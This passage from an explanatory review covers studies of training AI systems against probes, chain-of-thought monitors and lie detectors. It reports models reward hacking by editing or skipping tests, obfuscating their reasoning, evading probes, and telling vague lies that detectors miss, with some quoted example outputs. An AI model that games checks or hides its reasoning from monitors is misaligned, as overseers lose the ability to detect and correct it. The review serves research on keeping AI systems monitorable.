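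This is why Nanda worries more about retrained probes than about frozen ones. He thinks developers can probably fit a new probe that works after training against a frozen one. If they retrain the probe every hundred steps or so, the model may end up with representations that no simple probe can read. He also thinks, with some regret, that retraining would probably make the method more effective.

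The harmfulness experiment is a direct test, and so far it mostly supports Nanda's guess about effectiveness and not his worry. When the researchers kept updating the probe, its direction turned by up to about 90 degrees, the angle between h₁ and h₂ in the example, but the models also became much less harmful. Fitting a new probe from scratch after each update had similar effects. New linear probes scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on models trained against a linear probe in either way, and between 0.84 and 0.87 on models trained against a set of sixteen non-linear probes. The only sign of the problem he fears was that some later layers became harder to read when the researchers had refitted the probe from scratch.

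This evidence has limits. The runs lasted only 50 updates and included a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model and so limits how much training can reorganise the model. The researchers also fitted and tested the new probes on completions that the trained models had not written. The scores therefore show that the models still distinguish harmful text from harmless text when they read it, but are weaker evidence about whether a new probe would catch whatever harmful text the models still write.

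The models' behaviour also didn't change quite as intended. They almost never refused outright. When asked how to make a bomb, one of them explained that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers, particularly from one of the models, were broken text. The probe penalty discourages certain activations without specifying what a good answer would be.

A commenter on *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* suggests refitting the probe at every training step and differentiating through the fitting procedure. The gradient would then account for how the probe changes when the activations change, so merely shifting the activations would not lower the loss. The commenter accepts that the probe would still miss a non-linear encoding, but doubts that gradient descent would find one, because it would complicate the model's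 internals without making the model any better at its tasks. Nobody seems to have tested this version.

### Whether a reward mostly changes behaviour

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* defends using a probe as a reward but rejects putting it in the loss. It argues that reinforcement learning selects among things the model already does. If a model makes 32 attempts at a task and an accurate probe flags 16 of them as cheating, almost all of the other 16 will be honest, so the update mainly reinforces honesty.

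A gradient through the probe has no such limit. Cheating probably depends on circuits throughout the network, but the probe reads only one direction. Gradient descent rotates that direction slightly because this is much easier than dismantling the circuits.

The essay argues that if cheating explains 99% of the variance in the probe's reading and probe error explains 1%, and the two are about equally easy to change, then training will change the cheating proportionally faster. This is correct for a single step, because when a reward penalises the sum of two independent quantities, one round of selection shifts the average of each in proportion to its variance, here 99 to 1.

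But as training reduces cheating, more of the remaining pressure falls on the probe. If a model cheats in half its attempts, and each attempt counts as 1 for cheating and 0 otherwise, the variance from cheating is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If probe error makes up 1% of the total variance, its variance is about 0.0025. When the model cheats in only one attempt in a hundred, the variance from cheating falls to 0.0099, and probe error, if it hasn't changed, accounts for about 20% of the total. At one cheat in a thousand, it accounts for about 70%.

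A second problem is that the task reward can make rare undetected cheats common if they earn more than honest attempts. Suppose there is one undetected cheat for every hundred honest attempts, and the penalty eliminates every cheat that the probe detects. An undetected cheat earns 1 point, and an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average because the tasks are hard. As a crude model of reinforcement learning, multiply the share of each kind by its reward in every round. The ratio of undetected cheats to honest attempts then grows by a factor of 2.5 per round. The two are about equally common after five rounds, and undetected cheats make up 71% of all attempts after six.

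The experimental results are mixed. *Steering RL Training*, posted in December 2025, reports on a small language model learning to solve programming problems in an environment with a loophole that let it replace the function that tested its code. Without intervention, the model learned to cheat this way in 79% of its answers, which failed the real tests and passed only the model's own. With a penalty based on a probe, and no gradient through the probe, the rate was 0% in all three runs. The probe was only 80% accurate during training, yet it did better than a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, which left an average cheating rate of 15%.

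In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) got a less encouraging result with the same model and the same kind of loophole. They ran each set-up ten times, for twice as many steps. Their main probe was trained on other datasets, whereas the probe in the earlier experiment was trained on examples of this particular cheat. Most runs against the main probe ended in reward hacking.

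The order of events fits the two terms of the gradient. The model first found cheats that the probe already misread, which needs only a change in the text. The activations shifted only after cheating had become common. The probe's reading of the same text was then lower on the trained model than on the original, by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. A reward alone can therefore change representations indirectly.

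Wong and colleagues also tested which kind of probe error is harmful. They built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as real probes and judging models of the same or higher accuracy. Against the 90% monitor, cheating earned an expected 0.8 points and an attempt at solving the problem earned about 1.25. The model could not improve the odds for cheating by changing its style, because random errors have no pattern to learn. Real errors cluster around particular kinds of text, and the model can shift towards writing those kinds. This is the weakness in the variance argument, which infers safety from the probe's accuracy at the start.

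They also trained a probe on cheating from three earlier unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with the same random seeds, using the probe as a penalty. The model didn't learn to cheat, and the probe's readings didn't drift. On seven new seeds, the penalty also suppressed cheating but damaged the probe, whose readings of the same text drifted down by 0.32.

A comparison in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* favours training without passing gradients through the probe. When a frozen probe was part of the loss, a small model trained on toxic comments wrote toxic replies 35% of the time, compared with 38% without the probe. In another set-up, the probe only chose which of five candidate replies the model should learn to prefer and which to avoid. Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and newly fitted probes still reached an AUROC of 0.926. When an ordinary text classifier chose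 instead, toxic replies fell to 11%, but new probes reached only 0.770, which is odd because that training did not use a probe. Each condition had a single run, and the two set-ups trained on different tasks, so this is a hint at most.

Someone replying to Nanda guesses the opposite about rewards. The commenter thinks a gradient through one probe will most likely break only that probe, whereas a model trained by reward would learn to think in ways that evade more probes. This is plausible because a reward carries no information about which direction the probe reads, so a way of evading that probe may well work on others. But the commenter also notes that training on reward models doesn't seem to have ruined interpretability, even though these models, which developers have long used to score outputs, are often just a linear readout from a network's last layer, much like a probe.

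Gupta and Jenner (2025), in *RL-Obfuscation*, found some support for the guess when they rewarded models for evading a probe, without passing gradients through the probe. The evasion carried over to several other probes, but not to those that take the highest reading anywhere in a text or learn which parts to attend to. About 70% of the drop in detection came from changes in what the model wrote. Because they explicitly rewarded evasion, the result shows that reinforcement learning can find ways to evade a probe, but not how often it would do so in ordinary training.

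The essay that makes the variance argument concedes that the argument probably fails against a superintelligence that reasons about how to subvert the probe. In the comments, its author ranks four designs from worst to best: backpropagating through the probe, using the probe's output as a reward, doing the same with a probe that reads a frozen copy of the model, and Steven Byrnes's proposal to separate what a model believes from what it wants.

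### Byrnes's separation of beliefs and desires

Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz that training language models on interpretability signals in the straightforward way is almost certainly a very bad idea. His proposal is for a different kind of system, modelled on the human brain.

He starts from compassion, noting that people feel bad when they see a friend suffer and also when they merely believe that a friend far away is suffering. He infers that the brain's reward system responds to particular patterns inside a learned model of the world, which makes the reward system a sort of interpretability tool. Yet this doesn't generally cause people to lose their ability to understand suffering.

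His explanation is that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. It updates beliefs when its predictions turn out wrong, and desires in response to rewards. In his simplified version, a desire is a weighted sum over beliefs that scores how good each thought or plan seems. The tool reads the beliefs and changes the reward, but the reward changes only the desires, not the beliefs the tool reads.

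In the two-number example, let (h₁, h₂) be the model's belief about a plan, and let the score a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ measure how strongly the model favors the plan. A plan to cheat has the belief (2, 0). With a₁ = 1, its score is 2, so the model favors cheating. The penalty can lower a₁ to −1, which changes the score to −2, but it can't change the belief. The probe on h₁ therefore still reads 2, even though the model no longer favors cheating.

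On 13 February 2026, after a discussion with Rhys Gould, Byrnes added a correction about a system that already has two deceptive plans among its beliefs, one that sets off the probe and one that doesn't. The prediction errors would not create or favour the undetected plan, but if the system happens to try it, the reward will make the system repeat it more often. A partly hidden plan may also earn a partial reward, so the system could reach a fully hidden one in small steps. In the example, the undetected plan would have the belief (0, 2), and training would raise a₂.

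The correction brings his proposal closer to the variance argument. Separating beliefs from desires removes the direct training pressure on representations, but not the selection among existing plans. He still considers the design much less obviously doomed than the usual one, because the reward can't directly change what the system has learned about the world.

To build this in a neural network, someone would have to find or create the separation. Gradient routing, the method that a commenter on his post suggests, would then apply a mask to each update:

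$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\,(m \odot \nabla_\theta L)$$

The mask m has a 1 for every weight that holds desires and a 0 for every weight that holds beliefs, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Applying the mask is easy, but it is hard to tell which weights hold desires and which hold beliefs. Developers might be able to find the right weights in a finished model, or they might have to impose that separation from the start of training, which could make the model less capable. The commenter also asks whether any version would avoid indirectly optimising against the tool.

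Byrnes himself calls language models' lack of separate beliefs and desires a huge difference from brains. According to the variance essay, the design will probably also be hard to fit to models that first learn to predict text and only later learn from rewards.

Another commenter objects that the brain's tool may be robust, suspecting that compassion survives because modelling other people accurately is useful for so much else. Byrnes replies that this usefulness protects the model of other people, but not the link between that model and the reward. He thinks this link often fails in humans. He gives the example of some autistic adults who find the reaction to eye contact overwhelming and learn to relate to people in ways that don't trigger it. They may understand perfectly well that someone is angry without having the usual immediate reaction, which in his terms means that the tool no longer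 responds to an accurate belief.

Another commenter doubts that the brain has such a mechanism for anything as complicated as caring about other people's mental states, though it might have one for simpler goals, such as moving an object. If the commenter is right, the proposal loses its main evidence that the design works, but the argument about which updates can reach the beliefs would still hold for a machine built that way.

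## Training on the written chain of thought

The chain of thought counts as an interpretability signal because it can show how a model reached its answer. It differs from activations in two ways that matter for training: people can read it directly, and the policy writes it.

A monitor for a model's chain of thought is easy to build because the text is readable. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, point out that the word "elephant" means much the same in the reasoning of almost any large language model, while the activations that represent an elephant can differ between training runs. A developer can therefore ask an ordinary chatbot to read another model's reasoning, without collecting examples and fitting a probe. But the text covers only a small part of the computation and may leave out what the developer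 is looking for. Baker and colleagues found that such monitors were good at catching complicated cheats that take planning, but worse at catching simple ones, such as special formatting that fools a reward model.

A model's chain of thought is monitorable if a monitor can use it to predict some property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. The text doesn't have to be a complete account of the model's thinking. A monitor can fail because the text lacks the information or because the monitor can't interpret it, for example if the model reasons in French and the monitor can read only English. If a second monitor succeeds on the same text, the information was there, but if every monitor fails, nobody can tell which problem was the cause.

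A reward based on a probe changes the activations on a given text only as a side effect, which shields them from direct training pressure. A chain of thought lacks this protection because the policy writes the text that the monitor reads. A fixed monitor always gives the same reasoning z the same score s(z), so the gradient term ∇s is zero and the whole penalty acts through ∇log π(z), which changes what the model writes.

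### OpenAI's coding experiments

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published their experiments in March 2025. They first used a monitor without including its verdict in the reward. They trained a frontier model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini to add features to software, and rewarded it when its code passed automatic tests. During training, the model found two cheats that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the program skip tests.

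The monitor was GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, prompted to judge whether the attempt involved cheating. Both cheats left recognisable strings in the code, so the researchers could count the cheats afterwards and compute each monitor's true positive rate, the share of real cases it caught.

| Monitor | Early exit | Skipped tests | Both cheats | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
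| GPT-4o, actions and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini, actions and reasoning | 17% | 6% | 12% | 83% |

Precision is the share of flagged attempts that contained one of the two cheats. It understates the monitors' quality, because they were also looking for other kinds of cheating. The smallest monitor often failed to return a verdict, so its low score may reflect trouble with long prompts more than an inability to recognise cheating.

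For the next experiment, the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. They trained a less advanced model on similar tasks and deliberately left it able to edit the tests, though they instructed it not to. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after the researchers undid the model's changes to the tests. This definition misses other kinds of cheating, so the measured rate is a lower bound. The monitor was again GPT-4o, but it now read only the reasoning.

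Without a penalty, the model cheated increasingly often during training, and by the halfway point the monitor caught almost every case. The researchers then trained a model that earned its reward only if it passed the tests and did not trigger the monitor. This model solved more tasks honestly than the first and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the work, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), that penalising "bad thoughts" does not stop most of the misbehaviour.

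The researchers also compared the penalty with a filter, in which the model makes up to 32 attempts at a task and the developer accepts the first one that passes the monitor. Early in training, even when both models went through the filter, the penalised model produced more honest solutions than the unpenalised one and no more cheating. About a quarter of the way through, the share of accepted attempts that were cheats began to rise quickly for the penalised model but stayed low for the unpenalised one. Midway through training, the unpenalised model often failed to produce an acceptable attempt in 32 tries, but the developer can see that failure, which makes it much better than unknowingly accepting cheats.

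In principle, developers could stop the run just before the monitor stops working and keep the early gains. Baker and colleagues could find that point because they had built tasks on which they could count cheating without relying on the monitor. Developers have no such count for most real tasks.

### Levy's objection

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises a comment in which Josh Levy objected to the experiment. The monitor could not see the model's actions, so the model could keep its intention out of the text while cheating openly in the code. Levy argues that this made obfuscation the easiest option. If the monitor had also read the code, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than disguising both the text and the code.

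The researchers hid the actions from the monitor to isolate the effect on the reasoning. They agree that cheats this simple can escape detection only because the monitor doesn't see the actions. The objection therefore limits what the experiment shows about penalties in general. Levy gets some support from the experiment mentioned earlier, in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 inserted hidden vulnerabilities into code but could not evade two monitors together.

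Levy's objection is about whether the model would still cheat. Whether its reasoning would still be informative is a separate question. In the frontier run, access to the reasoning raised the monitor's true positive rate from 60% to 95%. If a penalty removed the useful information from the reasoning, a monitor that read everything would lose most of that 35-point advantage over one that read only the actions, and the remaining cheats would tend to be the ones whose code also looks innocent. Whether that would happen depends on whether the fuller monitor makes honesty the easier option, which this experiment could not test.

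### Pressure that comes from outputs

Baker and colleagues recommend not putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought. The obvious way to follow this advice is to use monitors to penalise only the model's outputs. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, reports two ways this training can still obfuscate the reasoning.

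Training a model to produce safe-looking outputs may also make its written reasoning look safe, for two reasons. First, the same weights write both, so the learned behaviour may generalise from the output to the reasoning. Second, the output follows the reasoning and depends on it, so safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely, and training then reinforces both.

The policy gradient makes the effect of order easy to see. Suppose the task reward R and the penalty P both depend only on the output o:

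$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(o) - \lambda P(o))\,(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid z))\big]$$

The penalty multiplies ∇log π(z), even though nobody has graded the chain of thought z. Suppose the output monitor flags 60% of the outputs that follow an open plan to cheat, but only 20% of those that follow reasoning without such a plan. If each flag subtracts 1 point from the reward, samples with an open plan lose 0.6 points on average and the others lose 0.2. Training will therefore make open plans rarer, even if the model cheats equally often either way.

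The paper tests a mitigation for each mechanism. To limit generalisation, one model writes the reasoning and a separate model writes the output, so training on the output doesn't change the weights that produce the reasoning. To eliminate the effect of order, the penalty on the output applies only to the output's tokens, which removes the term λP(o)∇log π(z) from the gradient. The task reward still trains the reasoning. The paper reports that the mitigations achieve a Pareto improvement over regular training in monitorability and task performance, meaning neither had to get worse for the other to get better.

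Reasoning may also become less informative when training involves no monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that large amounts of reinforcement learning on outcomes might remove the incentive to reason legibly. Earlier training methods relied mostly on data that people had written or judged, which kept the model's text close to human language.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, observed something like this in small models. They trained on three tasks with built-in loopholes:

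- Python problems with two visible tests and one hidden one, where the model earned its reward by passing the visible tests.
- Hard mathematics problems, where the grader accepted the right answer or any negative number.
- Translating theorems into the formal language Lean, where the model earned its reward for any statement that compiled, including empty ones.

When the model was trained with only the task reward, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply on the mathematics and Lean tasks. Rewarding the model for passing the monitor lowered the monitor's accuracy further on the mathematics, Lean and Python tasks. On the Python problems, the model cheated less for about the first 400 of 1,500 steps, then returned to cheating in ways that the monitor missed, as Mowshowitz had predicted.

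These runs provide little evidence of how often a model would discover such loopholes unaided, because the researchers first fine-tuned the Python model on examples of cheating, and the instructions for the mathematics task contained hints about the loophole. The runs do show that once a model has learned to cheat, its reasoning can stop reflecting the cheating, even if nobody penalises the model for admitting it.

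### Obfuscation on unseen tasks

Hadida, Bhanji and colleagues (2026) tested whether the habit stays within the tasks on which a model learned it. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions whose prompts contained leaked information, such as the grader's scores. The instructions told the model to ignore the leak, but the reward favoured answers that used it. A second model acted as overseer and penalised text that showed the answer relied on the leak. The overseer read the reasoning in some runs and only a summary written after it in others.

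The experiments used two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, trained on three of the sets at a time and tested on the fourth. The models were also tested on medical questions in which the user held a dangerous false belief. With the penalty on the reasoning, the models used the leaks on the training tasks almost every time, and the monitor flagged almost none of this cheating. On the unseen tasks, including the medical ones, the models still cheated and the monitor still caught very little. Penalising only the summary had a similar effect.

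The result shows that carry-over is possible, but not how common it is. The researchers ran each set-up four times, and their published training curves are the clearest examples. The effect was weaker when they presented the leaked information as ordinary prose instead of in a marked block. With that format, the larger model showed the effect for two of the four held-out sets, but not consistently for the other two. The tasks were also easy to cheat on without any written reasoning.

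A model may even learn to obfuscate its reasoning from documents. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reproduced an experiment in which GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, learned from invented documents to conceal product defects from customers. Further documents described a monitor that read the model's reasoning and would have the model shut down for planning such concealment. The documents contained no examples of obfuscated reasoning, and no reward acted on the reasoning. The resulting model denied the defect in 55.6% of the relevant conversations, and the monitor caught only 39.5% of those denials.

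### When the two rewards conflict

Some training on written reasoning appears to do no harm, so a blanket warning is not very informative. Max Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way to predict the outcome in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (2026), which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses as a possible explanation for the mixed evidence. They split the reward into two parts:

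$$R = R_{\text{out}}(o) + R_{\text{CoT}}(z)$$

Kaufmann and colleagues consider a reward with two parts, one that depends only on the final output and one that depends only on the chain of thought. The output reward favours whatever computation produces a good output, while the chain-of-thought reward favours certain words in the reasoning. They assume that language models initially reason openly, because models have a strong tendency to do so. They classify each pair of rewards before training starts.

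- In-conflict rewards leave the model no text that scores well and also describes the computation it needs. If the model has to cheat to pass the tests and a monitor penalises reasoning about cheating, an honest account of its plan loses reward.
- Orthogonal rewards allow text that does both. If developers reward a model for writing in capital letters, it can still announce in capitals that it is about to cheat.
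- Aligned rewards favour text that also leads the model to better outputs. Developers might, for example, reward logically sound steps in a mathematics problem, which help the model to reach the right answer.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the scheme on two tasks. In one, the model inserted a backdoor into code and a monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, the model tracked the state of a coin through a series of flips and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. Monitorability dropped under in-conflict rewards and stayed high under orthogonal and aligned ones. The scheme also predicts that aligned rewards will improve monitorability, but this has weaker support because the main result was only that monitorability did not drop under them.

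In-conflict rewards were also harder to optimise, so some earlier experiments may have found no obfuscation because the training pressure was too weak or too short. Separate tests by OpenAI also suggest that the chain of thought is hard to control. Models often failed to follow instructions about how to write it, even after noting in the reasoning itself that they were failing. Larger models had more control, but control decreased with longer reasoning and with further training after the initial text-prediction stage. These tests are only indirect evidence about training, because reinforcement learning can teach a model things that it cannot do when asked.

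### How much the scheme explains

The scheme fits the main result of Baker and colleagues. Their model could pass the tests by cheating, but training penalized it for reasoning about cheating, so the rewards were in conflict.

The rewards in the early part of that run are harder to classify. On tasks the model could solve honestly, it could describe its real plan, pass the tests and avoid the penalty. The two rewards conflicted only where cheating earned more reward than an honest attempt. To classify the rewards in advance, a developer therefore needs to know how often the model can succeed honestly, which changes as it learns. That success rate also determined the outcome in the earlier numerical example about open cheating, hidden cheating and honesty.

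Length penalties also show that the class depends on the task. In the coin task, Kaufmann and colleagues classified a length penalty as in conflict with the output reward, because tracking the coin legibly took more text than the penalty allowed. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports a milder effect from training GPT-OSS-120B to reason briefly. A judge rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and clarity. Over 200 training steps, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on difficult science questions, but only from 3.96 to 3.87 on a broad set of exam questions.

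The scheme works less well for training on outputs alone. It implies that the reasoning should stay open, because without a reward on the reasoning there is no second term to conflict with the first. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows why this can fail. A penalty on the output also affects the reasoning, because the same weights produce both and the output comes after the reasoning. One could extend the scheme by treating such a penalty as an indirect reward on the reasoning. The experiment by Hadida and colleagues would then count as a case of conflict, because the reward favoured using a leak and the penalty discouraged admitting it. But a developer could no longer classify a run just by checking which text the reward function scores.

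The hardest case to explain is the drop in monitor accuracy that Anwar and colleagues saw when they trained with the task reward alone, which didn't penalise openness in either the reasoning or the output. This probably happened because the cheats required no reasoning, whereas Kaufmann and colleagues focus mainly on tasks where the model does the important computation in the text. Writing a negative number takes no planning, so the model could keep producing ordinary mathematical reasoning and then ignore it. Using a leaked answer to a multiple-choice question takes no planning either. If so, the scheme is most reliable for misbehaviour that a model has to work out in writing, and it doesn't cover cheats that a model can carry out without reasoning.

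### Rewarding informative reasoning

If reasoning can drift away from behaviour under ordinary training, leaving it alone may not be enough to keep it useful. Anwar and colleagues propose a reward that ties the two together. For a prompt x, the model makes K attempts, 16 in their experiments. Each attempt i then earns a score based on

$$\hat I_i = \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid z_i, x) - \log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_\theta(o_i \mid z_k, x)$$

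The score is the log of the ratio between the output's probability after its own reasoning and its average probability after the reasoning from all the attempts. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. If the output is equally likely after any of the reasoning, the score is zero. The training program divides the score by the length of the output and caps it. Averaged over attempts, the score estimates the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, a measure of how much one reveals about the other.

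The reward needs no labels of good and bad behaviour. It also can't guarantee that the reasoning reveals the right thing. Let Y be the property a monitor looks for, such as cheating. What the reasoning reveals about Y is the total minus what it reveals about the rest of the output:

$$I(Z;Y \mid X) = I(Z;O \mid X) - I(Z;O \mid X,Y)$$

Only the left side helps the monitor. The reward measures the first term on the right, and training could raise that term without raising the left side, for instance by making the reasoning more informative about the style of the code. Anwar and colleagues also show that reading the reasoning can improve an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 I(Z;Y|X)) over reading the prompt alone, so even a perfect monitor gains nothing from reasoning that contains no information about cheating.

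The reward worked fairly well, even when the model was also being rewarded for passing the monitor. The Python model stopped cheating, the mathematics model never started, and the Lean model cheated less but did not stop. In a separate test, the researchers told GPT-OSS-120B how the reward worked to see whether it would exploit it. A judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of attempts. However, the share of reasoning texts that contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% under the standard prompt to 26% or 55%, depending on what the prompt disclosed, so the reward can be manipulated to some extent.

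*Monitorability Is Trainable* then used a version of this reward to repair a Python model that had learned to evade its monitor. The repair used no task reward or feedback from the monitor. It focused on the least informative reasoning, and a constraint limited how much the model could change which output followed from a given piece of reasoning, so that it could not easily give its words a private meaning.

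| Python model | Cheating | Correct solutions | True positive rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Repaired without the constraint | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Repaired with the constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the constraint, undetected cheats fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%. Most of the drop came from the model writing reasoning that led to correct code, rather than from it admitting to cheats it used to conceal. The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheats.

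The same method also reduced denials in the model that had learned to deny product defects by training on documents. Its denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of them. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether these gains would survive further training, particularly if the reward again included a monitor's verdict.

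## Penalising what lie detectors find in a model's activations

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down. A lie detector that reads activations might catch some of it, so it is tempting to use one as a training signal. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has published two studies of this kind of training. One used a detector to help label training data, and the other penalised a model when deception probes responded to its work on coding tasks. In both, training produced honest models under some settings and models that evaded the detector under others.

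### A detector that helps with labelling

People who rate a chatbot's answers can unknowingly reward a lie, such as a claim to have fixed a program that is still broken. A careful check would expose the lie but costs too much to apply to every answer. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied using a lie detector to choose which answers get the careful check.

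They used other language models to write DolusChat, a set of 65,000 short conversations. Each contains some facts given to an AI assistant, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one, an entertainment app's log records that a faulty filter recommended unsuitable material to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one says there were no incidents. An answer counts as deceptive only if the facts in the conversation directly contradict it.

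The detector is a linear probe applied to the middle layer of a Llama model at the end of an answer. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the data, which they assumed a developer had paid to label reliably. They then ran it on the deceptive answers in the conversations set aside for preference training. If the detector flagged a lie, an expensive labeller reviewed the answer and strongly preferred the truthful alternative. If it missed the lie, a cheap labeller saw the pair and tended to prefer the lie.

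The labellers were simulated. Cundy and Gleave gave an undetected lie a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1, and turned these into preferences with a standard formula:

$$P(\text{truth preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}{e^{R_{\text{truth}}} + e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}$$

By this formula, an undetected lie beats the truth about 73% of the time and a detected lie about 12%, although the paper's text gives 5% for a detected lie.

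The researchers compared two ways of training on these preferences. DPO (direct preference optimisation) makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the model never writes its own answers during training. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a form of reinforcement learning that uses a second network, the reward model, trained to predict the labellers' preferences. The model being trained then writes eight answers to each question, and training reinforces those that the reward model scores above the average of the eight.

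In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, a talk about the study, Cundy stresses that the detector was not part of the reward function and affected the policy only through the preference data. The detector was also run on the original model's activations, both during labelling and in the main tests afterwards. The policy therefore could not evade it by changing its own activations, only by wording its lies differently.

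The method's main attraction is that it catches more lies with the same number of expensive checks. In an example from the paper, 10% of 120,000 answers are lies. A developer uses 3,000 checks to find 300 lies and train a detector, which then catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of truthful answers. Reviewing the flagged answers takes another 15,000 checks. Checking 18,000 answers at random would catch only 15% of the lies.

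### When the models lied

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises the results as over 85% deception in the bad case and under 25% in the good one. The 85% figure is for GRPO with a weak detector, meaning one with a true positive rate below about 70 to 75%. The paper's abstract gives the 25% figure for DPO at realistic true positive rates, but the essay also applies it to high true positive rates and strong KL penalties. GRPO with a very good detector can bring deception below 25%, as it did in three of the trained models.

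| Training method | Detector's true positive rate | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO the change was abrupt, but it is uncertain where it happened. It was at 70 to 75% in the main results, but at around 60% in an appendix for the same kind of reward model.

With DPO, lying increased gradually as the detector got worse. The increase would look similar if a model lied as often as lies were the preferred answer in the training data. Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO may be largely unable to learn which lies the detector misses, because it trains on only one pair of answers per question. If so, DPO models were more honest because they learned less from the same flawed incentive. The added honesty is useful to a developer, but a more effective version of DPO might lose it.

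The strength of the KL penalty, set by a coefficient β, also mattered for GRPO. The main runs used a β of 0.1. When the detector's true positive rate was about 68% and β was below 0.05, around 90% of answers were undetected lies, and that share fell as β rose. When the true positive rate was about 91%, β made much less difference. For DPO, β made no significant difference.

The lies that got past the detector were often vague. In one conversation, a visitor to a museum exhibit about a company's environmental record asked whether anyone had independently verified the record, which the assistant had made up. The deceptive answer in DolusChat was yes, and the detector gave it a probability above 0.9999 of being a lie. A model trained with GRPO falsely replied that the company's goals were part of its verified strategy and needed no independent verification. The detector gave this reply a probability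 of 0.00064 of being a lie.

Cundy and Gleave also fooled the detector by hand. They wrote a false answer full of words such as "unfortunately" that are common in the truthful answers, and it scored 0.07. The detector handled lies in Russian and in verse correctly, so it relied on more than style, but style affected it enough for training to exploit. At the weakest KL penalty they describe, 0.001, the policy converged on a single template that opened by announcing caution and then cited "initial reports".

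### Why a better detector favours honesty

With a true positive rate of t, a lie chosen at random earns

$$E[\text{lie}] = -1 \cdot t + 2(1 - t) = 2 - 3t$$

This comes to 0.2 if the detector catches 60% of lies and −0.7 if it catches 90%. The truth scores 1, so indiscriminate lying scores lower with either detector. It would score higher only if the detector caught less than a third of lies.

Yet GRPO models trained with detectors that had a true positive rate of around 60% lied almost all the time. They had learned to tell the kind of lies that the detector missed, which earn a reward of 2. Models find such lies more easily when the detector is weak.

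| True positive rate | Truth | Random lie | Lie known to escape | Undetected lies in 58,500 training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 23,400 |
| 90% | 1 | −0.7 | 2 | 5,850 |

To gain by lying, the policy has to choose its lies so that at least two escape detection for every one caught. The 60% detector misses two lies for every three it catches, so the policy has to improve that ratio threefold. The 90% detector misses one for every nine it catches, which requires an eighteenfold improvement. The better detector also leaves the reward model a quarter as many undetected lies to learn from.

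Measurements of a more capable reward model partly support this explanation. Cundy and Gleave trained this model on the true rewards instead of the simulated preferences. It recognised about 55% of undetected lies when the detector's true positive rate was 70%, but only about 35% when the rate was 88%. However, the policy's lying fell from about 90% to about 25% over the same range, and Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's mistakes alone could explain such a large change.

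The KL penalty works differently, by making it costly to move away from the starting model. If training finds the best possible trade-off between reward and KL penalty, the policy gives each answer y the probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where π₀(y) is the answer's probability under the starting model. Suppose that model lies in 20% of its answers, close to the 22% that Cundy and Gleave measured for the original Llama model. With β = 1, the trained policy lies 23% of the time with the 60% detector and 9% with the 90% detector. With β = 0.1, it lies more than 99% of the time with either.

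These values of β don't correspond exactly to the experiment's, because GRPO rescales rewards. But the calculation shows that when the KL penalty is weak, the best policy is still dishonest even with a 90% detector. The detector makes that policy harder to find. Cundy and Gleave interpret their results similarly, and attribute the honesty at 90% to the reward model not picking up on the few lies the detector missed.

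### Four outcomes of training against a probe

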